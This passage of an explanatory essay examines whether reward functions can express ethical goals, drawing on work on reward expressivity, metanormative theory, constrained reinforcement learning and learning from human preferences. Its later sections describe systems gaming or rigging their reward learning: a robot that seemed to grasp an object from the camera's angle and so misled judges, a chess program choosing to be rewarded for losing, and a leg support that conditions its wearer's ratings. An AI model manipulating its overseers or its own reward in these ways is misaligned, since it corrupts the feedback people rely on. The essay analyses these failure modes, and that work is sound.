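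5. Temporal indifference: adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse it.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a designer's preferences meet the first four conditions exactly when each history can be given a number such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. This number applies to a whole history, but a learning system needs a reward at each step. The designer could define the reward as the change in the number at each step, but calculating it would then require remembering everything that had happened so far.

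The fifth condition removes the need for this memory. It makes the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h equal to

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

This is the return from the first section, except that the discount factor can differ from step to step. Suppose arriving on time is 10 points better than arriving late, and γ is 0.9 for the step of driving past the library. Then driving past the library and arriving on time is 9 points better than driving past it and arriving late. Bowling and colleagues prove that such an r and γ exist if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions, and give an efficient method for constructing r and γ.

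Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and other psychologists have found that people's choices often violate the conditions that von Neumann and Morgenstern set. Bowling and colleagues reply that stating a goal is different from pursuing it. This is a fair answer if the violations are mistakes that people would correct, but it doesn't help with someone who has thought about a condition and rejects it.

### A goal with no reward function

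An ordinary request can easily break the fifth condition. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no reward function can express some goals if the reward may depend only on the current situation, the action and the next situation. Their central example has two situations with two actions in each, and the acceptable policies are those that choose differently in the two situations.

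Suppose a robot visits the bedrooms of two twins and gives each twin a red or a blue cup. The parents want the cups to be different colours and don't mind who gets which. A designer tries giving 6 points for a red cup in the first room and 7 for a blue one, then 3 for a red cup in the second room and 4 for a blue one.

| First cup, second cup | Acceptable | Return without discounting |
|---|---|---|
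| Red, blue | Yes | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Blue, red | Yes | 7 + 3 = 10 |
| Red, red | No | 6 + 3 = 9 |
| Blue, blue | No | 7 + 4 = 11 |

The acceptable policies tie, but giving both twins blue cups scores higher. Changing the rewards doesn't help, because the two acceptable returns together include each of the four rewards once, and so do the two unacceptable returns. Both pairs have the same sum, so the unacceptable policies can't both score lower than the acceptable ones.

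Abel and colleagues reach the same result by looking at optimal actions. If "red, blue" is optimal, then red is a best choice in the first room and blue in the second. If "blue, red" is also optimal, then blue is a best choice in the first room and red in the second. Both colours are then best choices in each room, so "red, red" and "blue, blue" are optimal too. Changing the discount factor makes no difference.

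Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by requiring only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one, even if the acceptable ones score differently. If the parents object only to two blue cups, no reward function can give the other three policies equal scores that are higher than the score for two blue cups. But a reward of 1 for each red cup and 0 for each blue cup gives the acceptable policies 2, 1 and 1, and the unacceptable one 0. The robot will then always hand out two red cups, even though the parents find the other two policies just as acceptable.

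Another goal that no reward function can express is "always move in the same direction" for a robot on a grid, when the situation is defined only by the robot's position. To see how common such goals are, Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies, 200 at a time, in small artificial worlds that mostly had four situations and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets could not be expressed by a reward function, and there were more of these when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. Designers don't choose their goals at random, so the tests can't show how often they would run into the problem.

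Abel and colleagues also found an efficient procedure that takes a complete description of the environment and either constructs a suitable reward function or reports that none exists. They prove that a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but no single one that works in both, so a designer who doesn't know where the robot will work may be unable to write one.

### Adding the past to the situation

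An engineer would fix the robot with the cups by letting it remember the colour of the first cup. If the description of the second room includes that colour, the engineer can give 1 point for a different colour and 0 for the same colour. Both acceptable policies then earn 1 and both unacceptable policies earn 0.

Bowling and colleagues' theorem explains why this works. After a red cup, blue is better than red, and after a blue cup, red is better than blue. The first step reverses the preference, which violates temporal indifference. Once the description of the second room includes the first cup, the designer is comparing different situations, so the preferences no longer conflict. Bowling and colleagues report that Abel and others later gave a general procedure for extending descriptions in this way.

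The same remedy works for some preferences about risk. Bowling and colleagues describe a system that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to take 0 or 1 more. A system that always takes 1 more ends with 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. A system that takes 1 more only after receiving 0 always ends with 1. If the designer subtracts more than 2 points from the average per unit of variance, the steady result scores higher. The best second choice then depends on the first result, so the description has to include that result.

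Abel and colleagues are cautious about rewards that depend on the past, because the number of possible pasts grows quickly. After 20 rooms with two colours of cup, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible pasts. A short summary is often enough, such as the number of red cups so far, but someone then has to decide which parts of the past matter. Promises are one part that does. If the robot told a resident that it would be back at four, leaving for another job at ten to four is worse than if it had made no promise. No reward can reflect this if the description of the situation leaves out the promise.

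So the two-situation proof is a weaker objection to using a single number than it first seems. It shows that a reward function can only be as good as the description it uses, and choosing that description can require moral judgement.

### Degrees, reasons and the drowning child

Even with a full description, rewards may have the wrong structure for morality. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) examine this possibility using metanormative theory, which studies concepts such as "good", "right" and "reason" wherever people use them, including in law and in decisions about their own interests.

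Knoks and Slavkovik distinguish evaluative terms, such as "good" and "better", from deontic terms, such as "forbidden" and "required". One act can be slightly better than another or much better, and some acts are neither good nor bad. But an act can't be partly forbidden, and on the standard view every act is either right or wrong. Since rewards come in degrees, they conclude that a reward can't by itself represent an act as forbidden. It could represent how good the act is, or perhaps how strong a reason there is to do it.

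One suggestion is that right and wrong can come in through the policy instead, with an act counting as right if it belongs to the best policy. This distinction is sharp but odd. If the best policy for a kitchen robot leaves the glasses spotless, then leaving one smear is wrong, and so is throwing a glass at someone. Most people would want to allow some acts that fall short of the best. The ranking of policies doesn't determine how far short an allowed act can fall, so the designer would have to set that limit separately.

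Another difficulty is that there are different kinds of reasons for and against an act. Smoking a cigarette is good for a smoker because it gives pleasure and bad because it harms the lungs, but a single reward can represent only one respect in which an act is good or bad. Knoks and Slavkovik also use a well-known example in which someone can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Saving the child is clearly right, but the promise still counts for something, which helps to explain why the rescuer should apologise to the friend.

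Suppose a designer gives 100 points for saving the child and subtracts 5 for breaking the promise. Nobody could tell from the total, 95, that the friend deserves an apology. An engineer could reply that the designer should keep the terms as well as the total. The reward functions for walking robots had up to 19 separate terms, and a log of the designer's terms would include the −5. This seems a good answer for the apology.

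A reason can outweigh another in one situation and not in the next. A child's welfare matters more than a promise when the child is drowning. If the child only has wet feet and the promise was to bring insulin to a diabetic friend, the promise matters more. A weighted sum can handle this pair of cases, because wet feet are a much smaller harm than drowning. It has more trouble with a promise made under threat, which is still a promise but may count for nothing, so the weight given to promises has to change.

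A reward function can do this too, since it can assign any number to any situation and action. But the designer then has to judge threats, promises based on a lie, and other such cases separately, and a short list of weights no longer captures the designer's view of promises.

### Verdicts on three systems

Knoks and Slavkovik apply their analysis to three existing proposals. In the first, from 2016, Abel, MacGlashan and Littman imagine a machine that doesn't know whether the ethical thing is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. It can bake, kill, or ask a companion which is right. Baking earns 1 point if baking is right, and killing earns 3 if killing is right. If wrong choices earn nothing, asking earns or loses no points, and the two possibilities are equally likely, the machine averages 2 points by asking first, 1.5 by killing at once and 0.5 by baking at once.

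Knoks and Slavkovik approve of one feature, a "true ethical utility function", because it gives words like "right" something to refer to. They object that asking first is the best policy only because it maximises expected reward, so the machine acts morally by accident. This seems a little harsh, since people usually admire someone who asks when in doubt. Their stronger objection is that in one of the two possible worlds, the reward function makes killing three people the best act. That is an odd thing for a moral theory to imply, even if the example is partly a joke.

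The second system plays the video game Pac-Man. Noothigattu and colleagues wanted it to score well without eating ghosts, although the game gives 200 points for eating a scared ghost. They trained one policy on the game's points and another on rewards inferred from demonstrations in which the player avoided eating ghosts. A separate program chose between the two policies at each moment. Knoks and Slavkovik think that moral terms don't properly apply to this system, because the inferred rewards mix game points with moral penalties. The mixture may not matter to an engineer who only wants the ghosts left alone, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the player spared a ghost on principle or because chasing it was a poor way to collect dots.

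Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues built the system that fits the analysis best. They give each value its own reward function and rank the values in a fixed order. The system first maximises the reward for the top-ranked value, then uses the second value to choose among the policies that achieve that maximum, and continues down the list. One of the values, "achievement", represents the system's own task and is never ranked first.

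Knoks and Slavkovik like the separate functions because they allow for different kinds of moral reason. They criticise the fixed order because it makes the same reason win every time. If a child's welfare ranks above promises, a child's wet feet outweigh promised insulin. They also argue that achievement belongs to self-interest and should come last, since a system that ranks it above a moral value will sometimes sacrifice that value to complete its task.

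These verdicts depend on the view that morality is made up of several kinds of reason. Knoks and Slavkovik say that their presentation is simplified, that philosophers disagree about much of it, and that it shouldn't be the only test of a system. A utilitarian who thinks that only happiness matters could consistently accept a single number.

### Whether a prohibition can be a large penalty

Engineers can represent "forbidden" simply by subtracting so many points that the act is never worthwhile. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a program that takes over a car when braking can't prevent a collision and either stays on course or swerves left or right. One optional term in its reward function subtracts 100 if the car swerves and hits at least one pedestrian. They present this as a version of Kant's principle that nobody may use a person merely as a means.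 They chose 100, which is larger than any reward the car could gain, so that the program would never choose such a swerve.

This is plausible in their simplified setting. Each scenario is a single decision, and the program receives the number of pedestrians in every direction. The part of the reward learned from people runs from −3 to 3 and has a weight of 0.7, so it can offset at most 2.1 of the 100 points. But their results are no evidence that the penalty works. The penalty is switched off by default, and the correct Kantian answer in all 200 scenarios was to keep to the course, so a program that ignored the pedestrians would get full marks. Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the run only as a check on their training software.

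When outcomes are uncertain, a penalty of 100 no longer works as a prohibition. As in the crash lottery, it only sets how much risk the car accepts, so the car would take a 1 per cent chance of losing the 100 points to gain 2. A larger penalty lowers the risk the car accepts, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

Continuity implies that if a fast trip is better than staying at home, and staying at home is better than killing someone, then some gamble between the fast trip and the killing is as good as staying at home. Anyone who thinks that no benefit justifies any chance of killing has to reject continuity, and the theorem of Bowling and colleagues implies that no reward function can express that view.

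Few people hold this view about driving, however, because every trip carries some chance of killing someone, and a car allowed no such risk could never be driven. A more sensible rule would forbid the car to steer into a person it has detected but allow the ordinary risks of traffic. But detection is also a matter of degree. If the camera image gives a 97 per cent probability that the shape ahead is a person, the designer has to decide whether that is high enough for the prohibition to apply.

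A follower of Kant could also reject the formula for a reason unrelated to the size of its penalty. When a car swerves away from five people and hits a sixth, the sixth hasn't clearly been used as a means, because the swerve would have saved the five even if nobody else had been there. The formula still subtracts 100, which equates hitting someone during a swerve with using that person. Philosophers have long argued about whether the two are the same.

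### Limits, fixed orders and weighted sums

Another approach is to keep the prohibition out of the reward. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, discuss a home-care robot that reminds someone to take medicine, helps them shower and makes breakfast. Rewarding the robot for finishing quickly is easy, but the fastest order may conflict with what the person expects: breakfast after the shower on most days, medicine after breakfast except on fasting days, and time to linger over coffee. Makarova and Abbas think it would be hard to find a reward that balances all this, so they write the expectations as a logical formula and use the reward only for the task.

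Their method handles formulas such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". It works in four steps.

1. Find any policy that satisfies the formula.
2. In each situation, list the actions that keep the probability high enough.
3. Switch to the listed action with the highest return, if it is an improvement.
4. Repeat until no switch helps.

Makarova and Abbas prove that the final policy satisfies the formula and that no single switch can improve it, but a better policy may exist that requires several switches at once. In a test with that formula in a world of six situations, far fewer than a real home has, the method stopped before reaching the best policy. Adding random switches helped, but no more than 42 of 100 runs found it.

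The formula also contains a number, and Makarova and Abbas expect readers to ask why a threshold should be 0.5 and not 0.51. They answer that engineers often derive such thresholds from the failure rates of components and from what is acceptable where the system will work. Although the failure rates are facts, deciding what is acceptable is still a value judgement.

The difference between limits, fixed orders and weighted sums is easiest to see in a single choice. Suppose a delivery robot can take the long way through an empty yard, with no risk of hitting anyone. Compared with the yard, a side corridor saves 5 minutes with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and the main corridor saves 8 minutes with a 20 in 10,000 chance. Each minute saved is worth 1 point.

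| Rule | Yard | Side corridor | Main corridor | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A collision costs 1,000 points | 0 | 4.9 | 6 | Main corridor |
| A collision costs 10,000 points | 0 | 4 | −12 | Side corridor |
| A collision costs 100,000 points | 0 | −5 | −192 | Yard |
| Risk of at most 5 in 10,000, then speed | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | Side corridor |
| Lowest risk first, then speed | Lowest risk | Higher risk | Highest risk | Yard |

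The limit and the middle penalty lead to the same choice here, but they would lead to different choices if a closed lift made the main corridor an hour faster. With the middle penalty, the corridor would score 60 − 20 = 40 points and the robot would take it, while the limit would still exclude it. The limit seems right for laundry, and hospitals may have other exclusions that no time saving should override. The penalty may be better when the robot is carrying blood that a surgeon needs at once.

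A limit gives the robot no credit for staying well below it. If the risk in the side corridor rose from 1 to 4 in 10,000, the robot would keep using that route. A fixed order instead lets even a tiny difference in risk outweigh speed. The robot would go round by the yard even if the side corridor saved an hour at a risk of one in a billion. Two routes seldom have exactly the same estimated risk, so speed would almost never affect the choice.

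Bowling and colleagues show that a limit on an average can violate the independence condition. Suppose the limit of 5 in 10,000 applies to the average risk per night. If the robot goes out every night, the side corridor is better, because the main corridor's risk of 20 in 10,000 exceeds the limit. If the robot goes out on only one night in five, the average risk in the main corridor drops to 4 in 10,000. The limit then allows the main corridor, which is better because it is faster. Yet people in the corridor on that one night still face a risk of 20 in 10,000. If the limit was meant to protect each of them, it should apply to each trip.

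According to Bowling and colleagues, Szepesvári showed in 2020 that designers can't in general replace such limits with a single reward. They also mention that Hausner dropped continuity in 1953 to allow values with several components, which a fixed order needs. A defender of the reward hypothesis can say that such goals are irrational, but that is a substantial ethical claim that the theorem doesn't prove.

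### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Even without prohibitions, a weighted sum can fail to favour a compromise between objectives, whatever the weights. In the earlier example, the molecule that scored 0.4 on both objectives always lost to at least one of the two extremes, which each scored 1 on one objective and 0 on the other. If it had scored 0.6 on both, it would have won whenever the weight on the first objective was between 0.4 and 0.6.

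Whether a weighted sum can select a compromise depends on where the compromise lies on a graph with one objective on each axis. The straight line between the two extremes passes through the point where both scores are 0.5, so a compromise that scores 0.6 on both lies outside the line and one that scores 0.4 on both lies inside it. Choosing by a weighted sum is like sliding a ruler in from the corner where both scores are highest, at an angle set by the weights, until it touches a molecule. The ruler can touch the compromise at 0.6 first, but it touches one of the extremes before it reaches the compromise at 0.4.

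The Pareto frontier is the set of options that can't be improved on one objective without getting worse on another. Researchers call it concave where it dents inward. *Goal-conditioned GFlowNets for Controllable Multi-Objective Molecular Design* (Roy, Bacon and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments that Roy later included in his thesis. The program in these experiments builds molecules piece by piece and learns to produce each one with a probability proportional to its reward. The dents in the frontier come from ranges of scores that the researchers ruled out, not from chemistry.

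In their alternative to weights, the user requests a direction on the graph, such as "equally good on both". A molecule's reward is the unweighted sum of its scores if it lies close enough to that direction, and zero otherwise. On a concave frontier, the correlation between what users asked for and what they got was 0.93 with this method and 0.83 with weights. On a frontier with several dents, the figures were 0.95 and 0.70. Even with weights, the program still produced a few molecules in the middle, because it also samples molecules that don't have the highest reward.

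Dents in the frontier can't be the whole explanation, since weights also did badly on one frontier that bulged outwards, at 0.67 against 0.95. Roy and colleagues repeated each experiment only three times, but the results varied little. Their method wastes computation on directions that contain no molecules unless it learns to avoid them, and the table it uses for this grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

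These results are evidence against weighted sums, not against single numbers, because the alternative method also gives each molecule one number once the user has chosen a direction. A designer could get a similar effect by using the lower of the two scores as the reward. The extremes would then get a reward of 0 and the compromise 0.4. GPT-5 did something like this for the humanoid with the package when it tied the reward to the hand with weaker contact.

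Whether the compromise is worth having depends on what the scores are for. Tossing a coin between the two extreme molecules gives an average of 0.5 on each objective, which is better than the compromise's 0.4. If only averages mattered, rejecting the compromise, as a weighted sum does, would be right. But a patient takes one drug, and a drug that binds perfectly but can't be swallowed safely is useless.

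### Options that are neither better, worse nor equal

The completeness condition rules out a common reaction to hard choices. Suppose a care-home robot has a free hour and can either take one resident round the garden or read to another. Its designer may think that neither is better and also deny that they are equally good. If the two were exactly equal, a small improvement to one, such as five more minutes of reading, would make it better. A designer who still can't rank them after the improvement didn't think they were equal.

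Bowling and colleagues distinguish having no preference from being indifferent, and cite the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of whether virtues such as justice and mercy can be compared. A reward function can't make this distinction, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal. If the two hours have equal rewards, adding five minutes of something good to one of them gives it the higher reward.

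A defender of single numbers can reply that one of the two hours really is better, and that a designer who knew the residents well enough would see which. This is probably true of many hard choices, but a designer could know exactly how each hour would go, down to what the residents would remember a week later, and still hesitate. Nor does the designer have to rank the options just because the robot must do something with the hour, as the defender might argue. People who can't rank two options often toss a coin or take turns.

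The difference affects the residents. If reading earns 5.1 points and the garden 5, a robot that maximises its reward will read every time, and the resident who wants to visit the garden will never go out. A designer who thinks the two can't be ranked has a reason to let the residents decide or to have the robot alternate.

Designers can at least state only the comparisons they believe. Bowling and colleagues note that Aumann developed a theory of preferences without completeness in 1962. The procedure of Abel and colleagues accepts a partial ranking and finds a reward function that fits it, if one exists. But that function still gives a number to every option, including the garden and the reading, so the robot will act on a ranking of the two that its designer never made.

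## Can the answer be learned from people?

A designer who can't rank an hour in the garden against an hour of reading could let the residents choose and have a program learn from their choices. This is now the most common way to avoid deciding what a reward function should score. People show what they want by picking between examples or going about their lives, and the program looks for a reward function that fits their behaviour. Gabriel thinks this still requires moral judgement, because someone has to decide whose behaviour the program learns from and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. How much is left to decide depends on how the program learns.

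### Turning comparisons into scores

Someone who can't say whether a somersault deserves 6 points or 7 can often say which of two somersaults looks better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that learns from such comparisons and works with large neural networks. It repeats four steps.

1. The learning system tries out its current policy, and a program selects pairs of clips from the results, each one or two seconds long.
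2. A judge watches both clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good or says that she can't compare them.
3. A reward model adjusts its scores so that they predict the judge's picks.
4. Reinforcement learning changes the policy to earn higher scores from the reward model.

To predict the picks, the reward model uses the S-shaped curve mentioned in the first section. If R(A) is the total score it gives to clip A, and exp(x) means the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, the formula for the curve is

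P(judge picks A over B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

A lead of 1 point gives A a 73 per cent chance, and a lead of 3 points gives it 95 per cent. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly gives the chance that one beats the other.

Suppose the reward model scores A 1 point higher than B. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the judge's pick. The penalty is 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Training adjusts the scores to minimise the total penalty over all the picks so far. Christiano and colleagues also assume that judges answer at random 10 per cent of the time, because people make mistakes even when the answer is obvious. The probability the model gives to either pick therefore never goes above 95 per cent.

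When a judge says she can't compare two clips, the system discards the pair, so the robot learns nothing from her answer.

### The backflip, and what followed

In the best-known experiment, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper learned to backflip, land upright and flip again from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the robot gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the meantime. DeepMind (2017), whose researchers collaborated on the work, stressed that nobody had to specify the goal in advance.

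The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the same trick. It multiplied the speed of backward rotation by a factor that grew with the robot's height and, more weakly, with two other measurements. The robot did flip, but OpenAI describes the result as "a lot less elegant". The formula had no term for elegance, and it is hard to think what one would measure, but the judge could assess it just by looking.

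The researchers made the comparisons themselves, though, and also decided which flip was more elegant, so it isn't surprising that they preferred the one trained on their own taste. They had a backflip in mind from the start, so the comparisons replaced the formula but didn't determine what to teach.

For the standard test tasks, most of the judges were contractors, who received one or two sentences describing each task. For a simulated four-legged robot, the instructions asked them to prefer clips in which it was "standing upright". The robot learned better from their comparisons than from computer-generated ones based on the task's official reward, which had a cruder bonus for staying upright. So a preference about posture reached the robot through the instructions to the judges. The researchers also removed the penalty for large torques from the official rewards for the test tasks, because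 nobody can see torque in a video.

People also have to keep judging during training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, a program playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept rallying endlessly.

The method behind the backflip is now used mainly on language models, where judges compare two answers to the same prompt. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. A program can check who the president of the United States is, but it can't check which poem is better. Lambert says that in practice developers use the method mostly to improve a model's particular skills, and seldom to measure how well it matches particular values.

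Some later methods drop parts of the original design. Direct Preference Optimization trains a language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In Constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, then trains on the revised versions. But where people's choices remain the standard, the model also learns their habits, including a liking for long or flattering answers.

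### What behaviour shows about wants

A program can also learn from what people do when nobody has asked them to judge anything. This is called inverse reinforcement learning because it starts from behaviour and works back to a reward function. For example, a program might infer a reward function from the behaviour of a man who lives on the second floor and always uses the lift.

| What he wants | How he chooses |
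|---|---|
| To save effort | Picks the option that saves most |
| To get more exercise | Gives in to whatever is easiest |
| To spend as much effort as possible | Picks the worst option for that |
| Nothing in particular | Takes the lift whatever he wants |

All four explanations predict the same behaviour. But a landlord who believed the first would make the lift faster, and one who believed the second might put up a sign for the stairs.

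Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove this in general. They call whatever turns a person's wants into actions a "planner". For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function, because a planner can produce the same behaviour whatever the reward. More observation wouldn't help, since the result holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. Asking the man wouldn't settle it either, because his answer is more behaviour to explain.

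Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that the problem can't be solved by choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit the data equally well. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs turns a program for "wants to save effort and chooses well" into one for "wants to spend effort and chooses badly", so the two are almost equally simple. The explanation that the person wants nothing is simpler than a realistic one, which would have to include all his biases, such as how far an irrelevant number affects what he will pay for chocolate.

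They argue for that last claim informally and call it a conjecture. The results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation was very short. The problem with the minus signs is harder to avoid, and it also affects learning from comparisons. If every score in the reward model changed sign, and judges tended to pick the clip they liked less, the formula would make the same predictions, so no set of comparisons could rule this out.

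Nobody thinks the backflip judges preferred the bad backflips, but that confidence comes from an assumption about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because they include a view of what counts as choosing sensibly. They connect this with the distinction between facts and values, which they trace to David Hume. They also say there is "no reason for despair". People judge each other's wants and mistakes every day and often agree, so they must share some assumptions, and a program might need only a few of them.

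One candidate assumption, from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues' *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), is that people make sensible use of limited time, attention and memory. Mistakes would then follow a pattern, and a decision made after long thought would be better evidence of what someone wants than a hasty one. If the man takes the stairs whenever he stops to think about it, he probably wants the exercise. Armstrong and Mindermann had already considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply.

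The suggestion seems right for someone who is just in a hurry. It is more debatable for someone who always talks himself into duties he hates, because his quick choices may be a better guide to what makes him happy. Designing a program to give more weight to his reflective choices means taking a position on which choices should count more.

### Choosing which parent to ask

A system that acts while it is still learning might change what the man wants, whereas a program that only watches can't. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues use the example of a child who is choosing a career and will accept the recommendation of whichever parent it asks first. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child will score 10 if it adopts the banker's standard and 1 if it adopts the doctor's, because success as a banker is easier. If the child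 knows all this and wants the highest score, it will ask its mother.

This is rigging, because the child chooses its standard by choosing whom to ask, so it isn't really learning anything. Suppose the mother lives far away, and the child loses 2 points by either standard if it makes the journey. The child still goes, because 10 − 2 = 8 beats the 1 point it would get by asking its father. Yet the journey lowers its score by both standards, from 10 to 8 as a banker and from 1 to −1 as a doctor. Armstrong and colleagues show that a system that can rig its learning may knowingly choose a loss like this.

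If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals an answer that already existed. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning "uninfluenceable". They show that a weaker condition, that the system can't change the average result, isn't enough. For example, suppose a program will play chess as white or black, depending on a coin toss, and will be rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, it can press a switch so that it is rewarded for losing instead. Whether or not it does, the reward is equally likely to be for a white win or a black win. But the program will press the switch, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

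They also give a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable, by having the system aim for what it would have learned if it had behaved in some fixed way. For instance, if the child aims for whatever its father would have told it, it gains nothing by visiting its mother. This removes the incentive to manipulate the learning process, but someone still has to choose the fixed behaviour, which in this example means choosing to ask the father rather than the mother.

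The child and the chess program are thought experiments. The nearest real case is the robot from the first section that only seemed, from the camera's angle, to grasp an object. It hadn't planned to deceive anyone, but its behaviour affected what the reward model learned. OpenAI's researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which helped the judges see depth. A subtler case would be a powered leg support that learns from its wearer's ratings and can earn good ones more easily at a slow pace. It could walk him slowly until he got used to that pace and sincerely rated it well.

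### Fifty-five judges against forty-five

So far the system has learned from one person. Suppose instead that 100 judges compare three gaits for a walking robot, and none of them makes a mistake.

| Judges | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Fast | Steady | Slow |
| 45 | Steady | Slow | Fast |

In head-to-head votes, fast beats both steady and slow by 55 to 45. But under the Borda count, a well-known voting rule, each judge gives 2 points to a first choice, 1 to a second and 0 to a last, so steady gets 145 points, fast 110 and slow 45.

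*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary preference learning ranks options by the Borda count, even though its users don't have to choose a voting rule. Fitting the earlier formula to these judges' choices gives scores of about 1.52 for steady, 0.99 for fast and 0 for slow. The reward model therefore predicts that 63 per cent of judges would pick steady over fast, but only 45 per cent do.

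It gets this wrong because it has no information about which judge made which comparison. One score per gait can't reproduce majorities of 55, 55 and 100 per cent together. The best fit instead matches each gait's average win rate, which is 72.5 per cent for steady, 55 for fast and 22.5 for slow. This gives the same ranking as the points.

The slow gait affects the result even though no judge ranks it first. Without it, the reward model would learn only from the 55 to 45 vote and would score fast above steady. So an engineer who decides whether to show the judges any slow robots also decides whether the trained robot will be fast or steady.

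Steady may well be the better choice, since no judge ranks it last and 45 rank fast last. Someone who thinks the majority should decide will disagree, and more comparisons won't settle the disagreement. The theorem also assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to come up. Christiano and colleagues chose pairs on which several versions of their reward model disagreed, so their system may not have followed the Borda count exactly, but it must have combined different judges' picks in some way.

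Judges who understand the rule can exploit it. If 36 of the 55 who prefer the fast gait falsely rank steady last, steady drops to 109 points, slow rises to 81, and fast wins with 110.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college, and learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families. Suppose 80 per cent of users are well off and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each, while it is worth 10 to each of the others. The average value of mentioning the grant is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so by that measure the chatbot should mention it. But four in five comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns not to mention it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average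 from comparisons alone, however many there are. They add that giving extra weight to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

They propose having the reward model estimate a spread of scores for each option, so that it can detect disagreement. They tested this on comparisons of chatbot answers, half judged on helpfulness and half on harmlessness, with no labels to show which were which. They then used prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25 per cent of these prompts. A model that used the low end of each spread did so for 13 per cent, and was nearly as good at recognising helpful answers (66 per cent against 68).

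This test covered only the scores, not chatbots trained on them, but it suggests that developers can at least find out where judges disagree. Using the pessimistic end of the scores is another rule for settling the disagreement, and it favours whoever objects most. That seems right for instructions on making a bomb, but for a robot's gait it might let a few people who dislike speed decide for everyone.

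### Six things a system could learn to follow

Even a single judge's choices can be evidence of several things. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for an AI system: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences (what the person would want if rational and well informed), interests and values. These targets can lead to quite different behaviour, for example when a man recovering from a hip operation tells his powered leg support, "Get me to the bus stop as fast as you can."

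| Target | What the leg support might do | Gabriel's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Run the motors at full power, even if he loses his balance | Literal obedience can defeat the purpose |
| Intentions | Get him there safely in time for the bus | He may be misinformed, or intend harm |
| Revealed preferences | Stop at the tobacconist's, as he does every morning | People choose things that harm them, and get used to having too little |
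| Ideal preferences | Walk slowly, because the bus is late and he doesn't know it | Someone has to correct his actual preferences, and an informed person can still want to do harm |
| Interests | Refuse to hurry, because a fall could undo the operation | What is good for him may wrong other people |
| Values | Let him take risks with his own hip, but not with other people on the pavement | People disagree about which values, and about who may choose them |

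Gabriel prefers the last, by which he means a set of principles that can accommodate the others. The principle in the table resembles John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they wish unless it harms someone else. Since people hold different principles, Gabriel then looks for fair procedures to choose among them.

Even when a system learns from comparisons, the designer still selects one of the six, often without noticing, by choosing what to ask the judges. The same judge, comparing the same two clips, can give opposite answers to "Which clip follows the instruction better?" and "Which would be better for him?" Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of asking people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, which would be good evidence that they would enjoy it, but not that they think developers should build it.

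### Preferences as evidence of something else

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that preferences are the wrong target, even for a system that serves only one person. One reason is that you can know that someone prefers A to B without knowing why. Two people might both prefer a slow gait, one because she is afraid of falling and the other because he likes to look at the gardens. On an indoor treadmill with a handrail, he may want to go faster, and so may she if the handrail reassures her enough. A system might predict this if it had learned their reasons, but not if it had learned only that they prefer slow to fast.

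They also argue that people don't have a complete list of preferences, but work many of them out when asked, from their reasons and values, and sometimes find that they can't rank the options at all. Preferences also change. If a man learns that his bus is late and stops wanting to hurry, a system can reasonably follow the better-informed preference. But suppose he takes up painting and slowly comes to care more about it than about his friends. Neither the earlier man nor the later one is better informed, so appealing to an ideal preference doesn't settle which of them to serve. Serving whatever he wants at the moment would give the system a reason to influence what he wants next, as with the leg support that got its wearer used to a slow pace.

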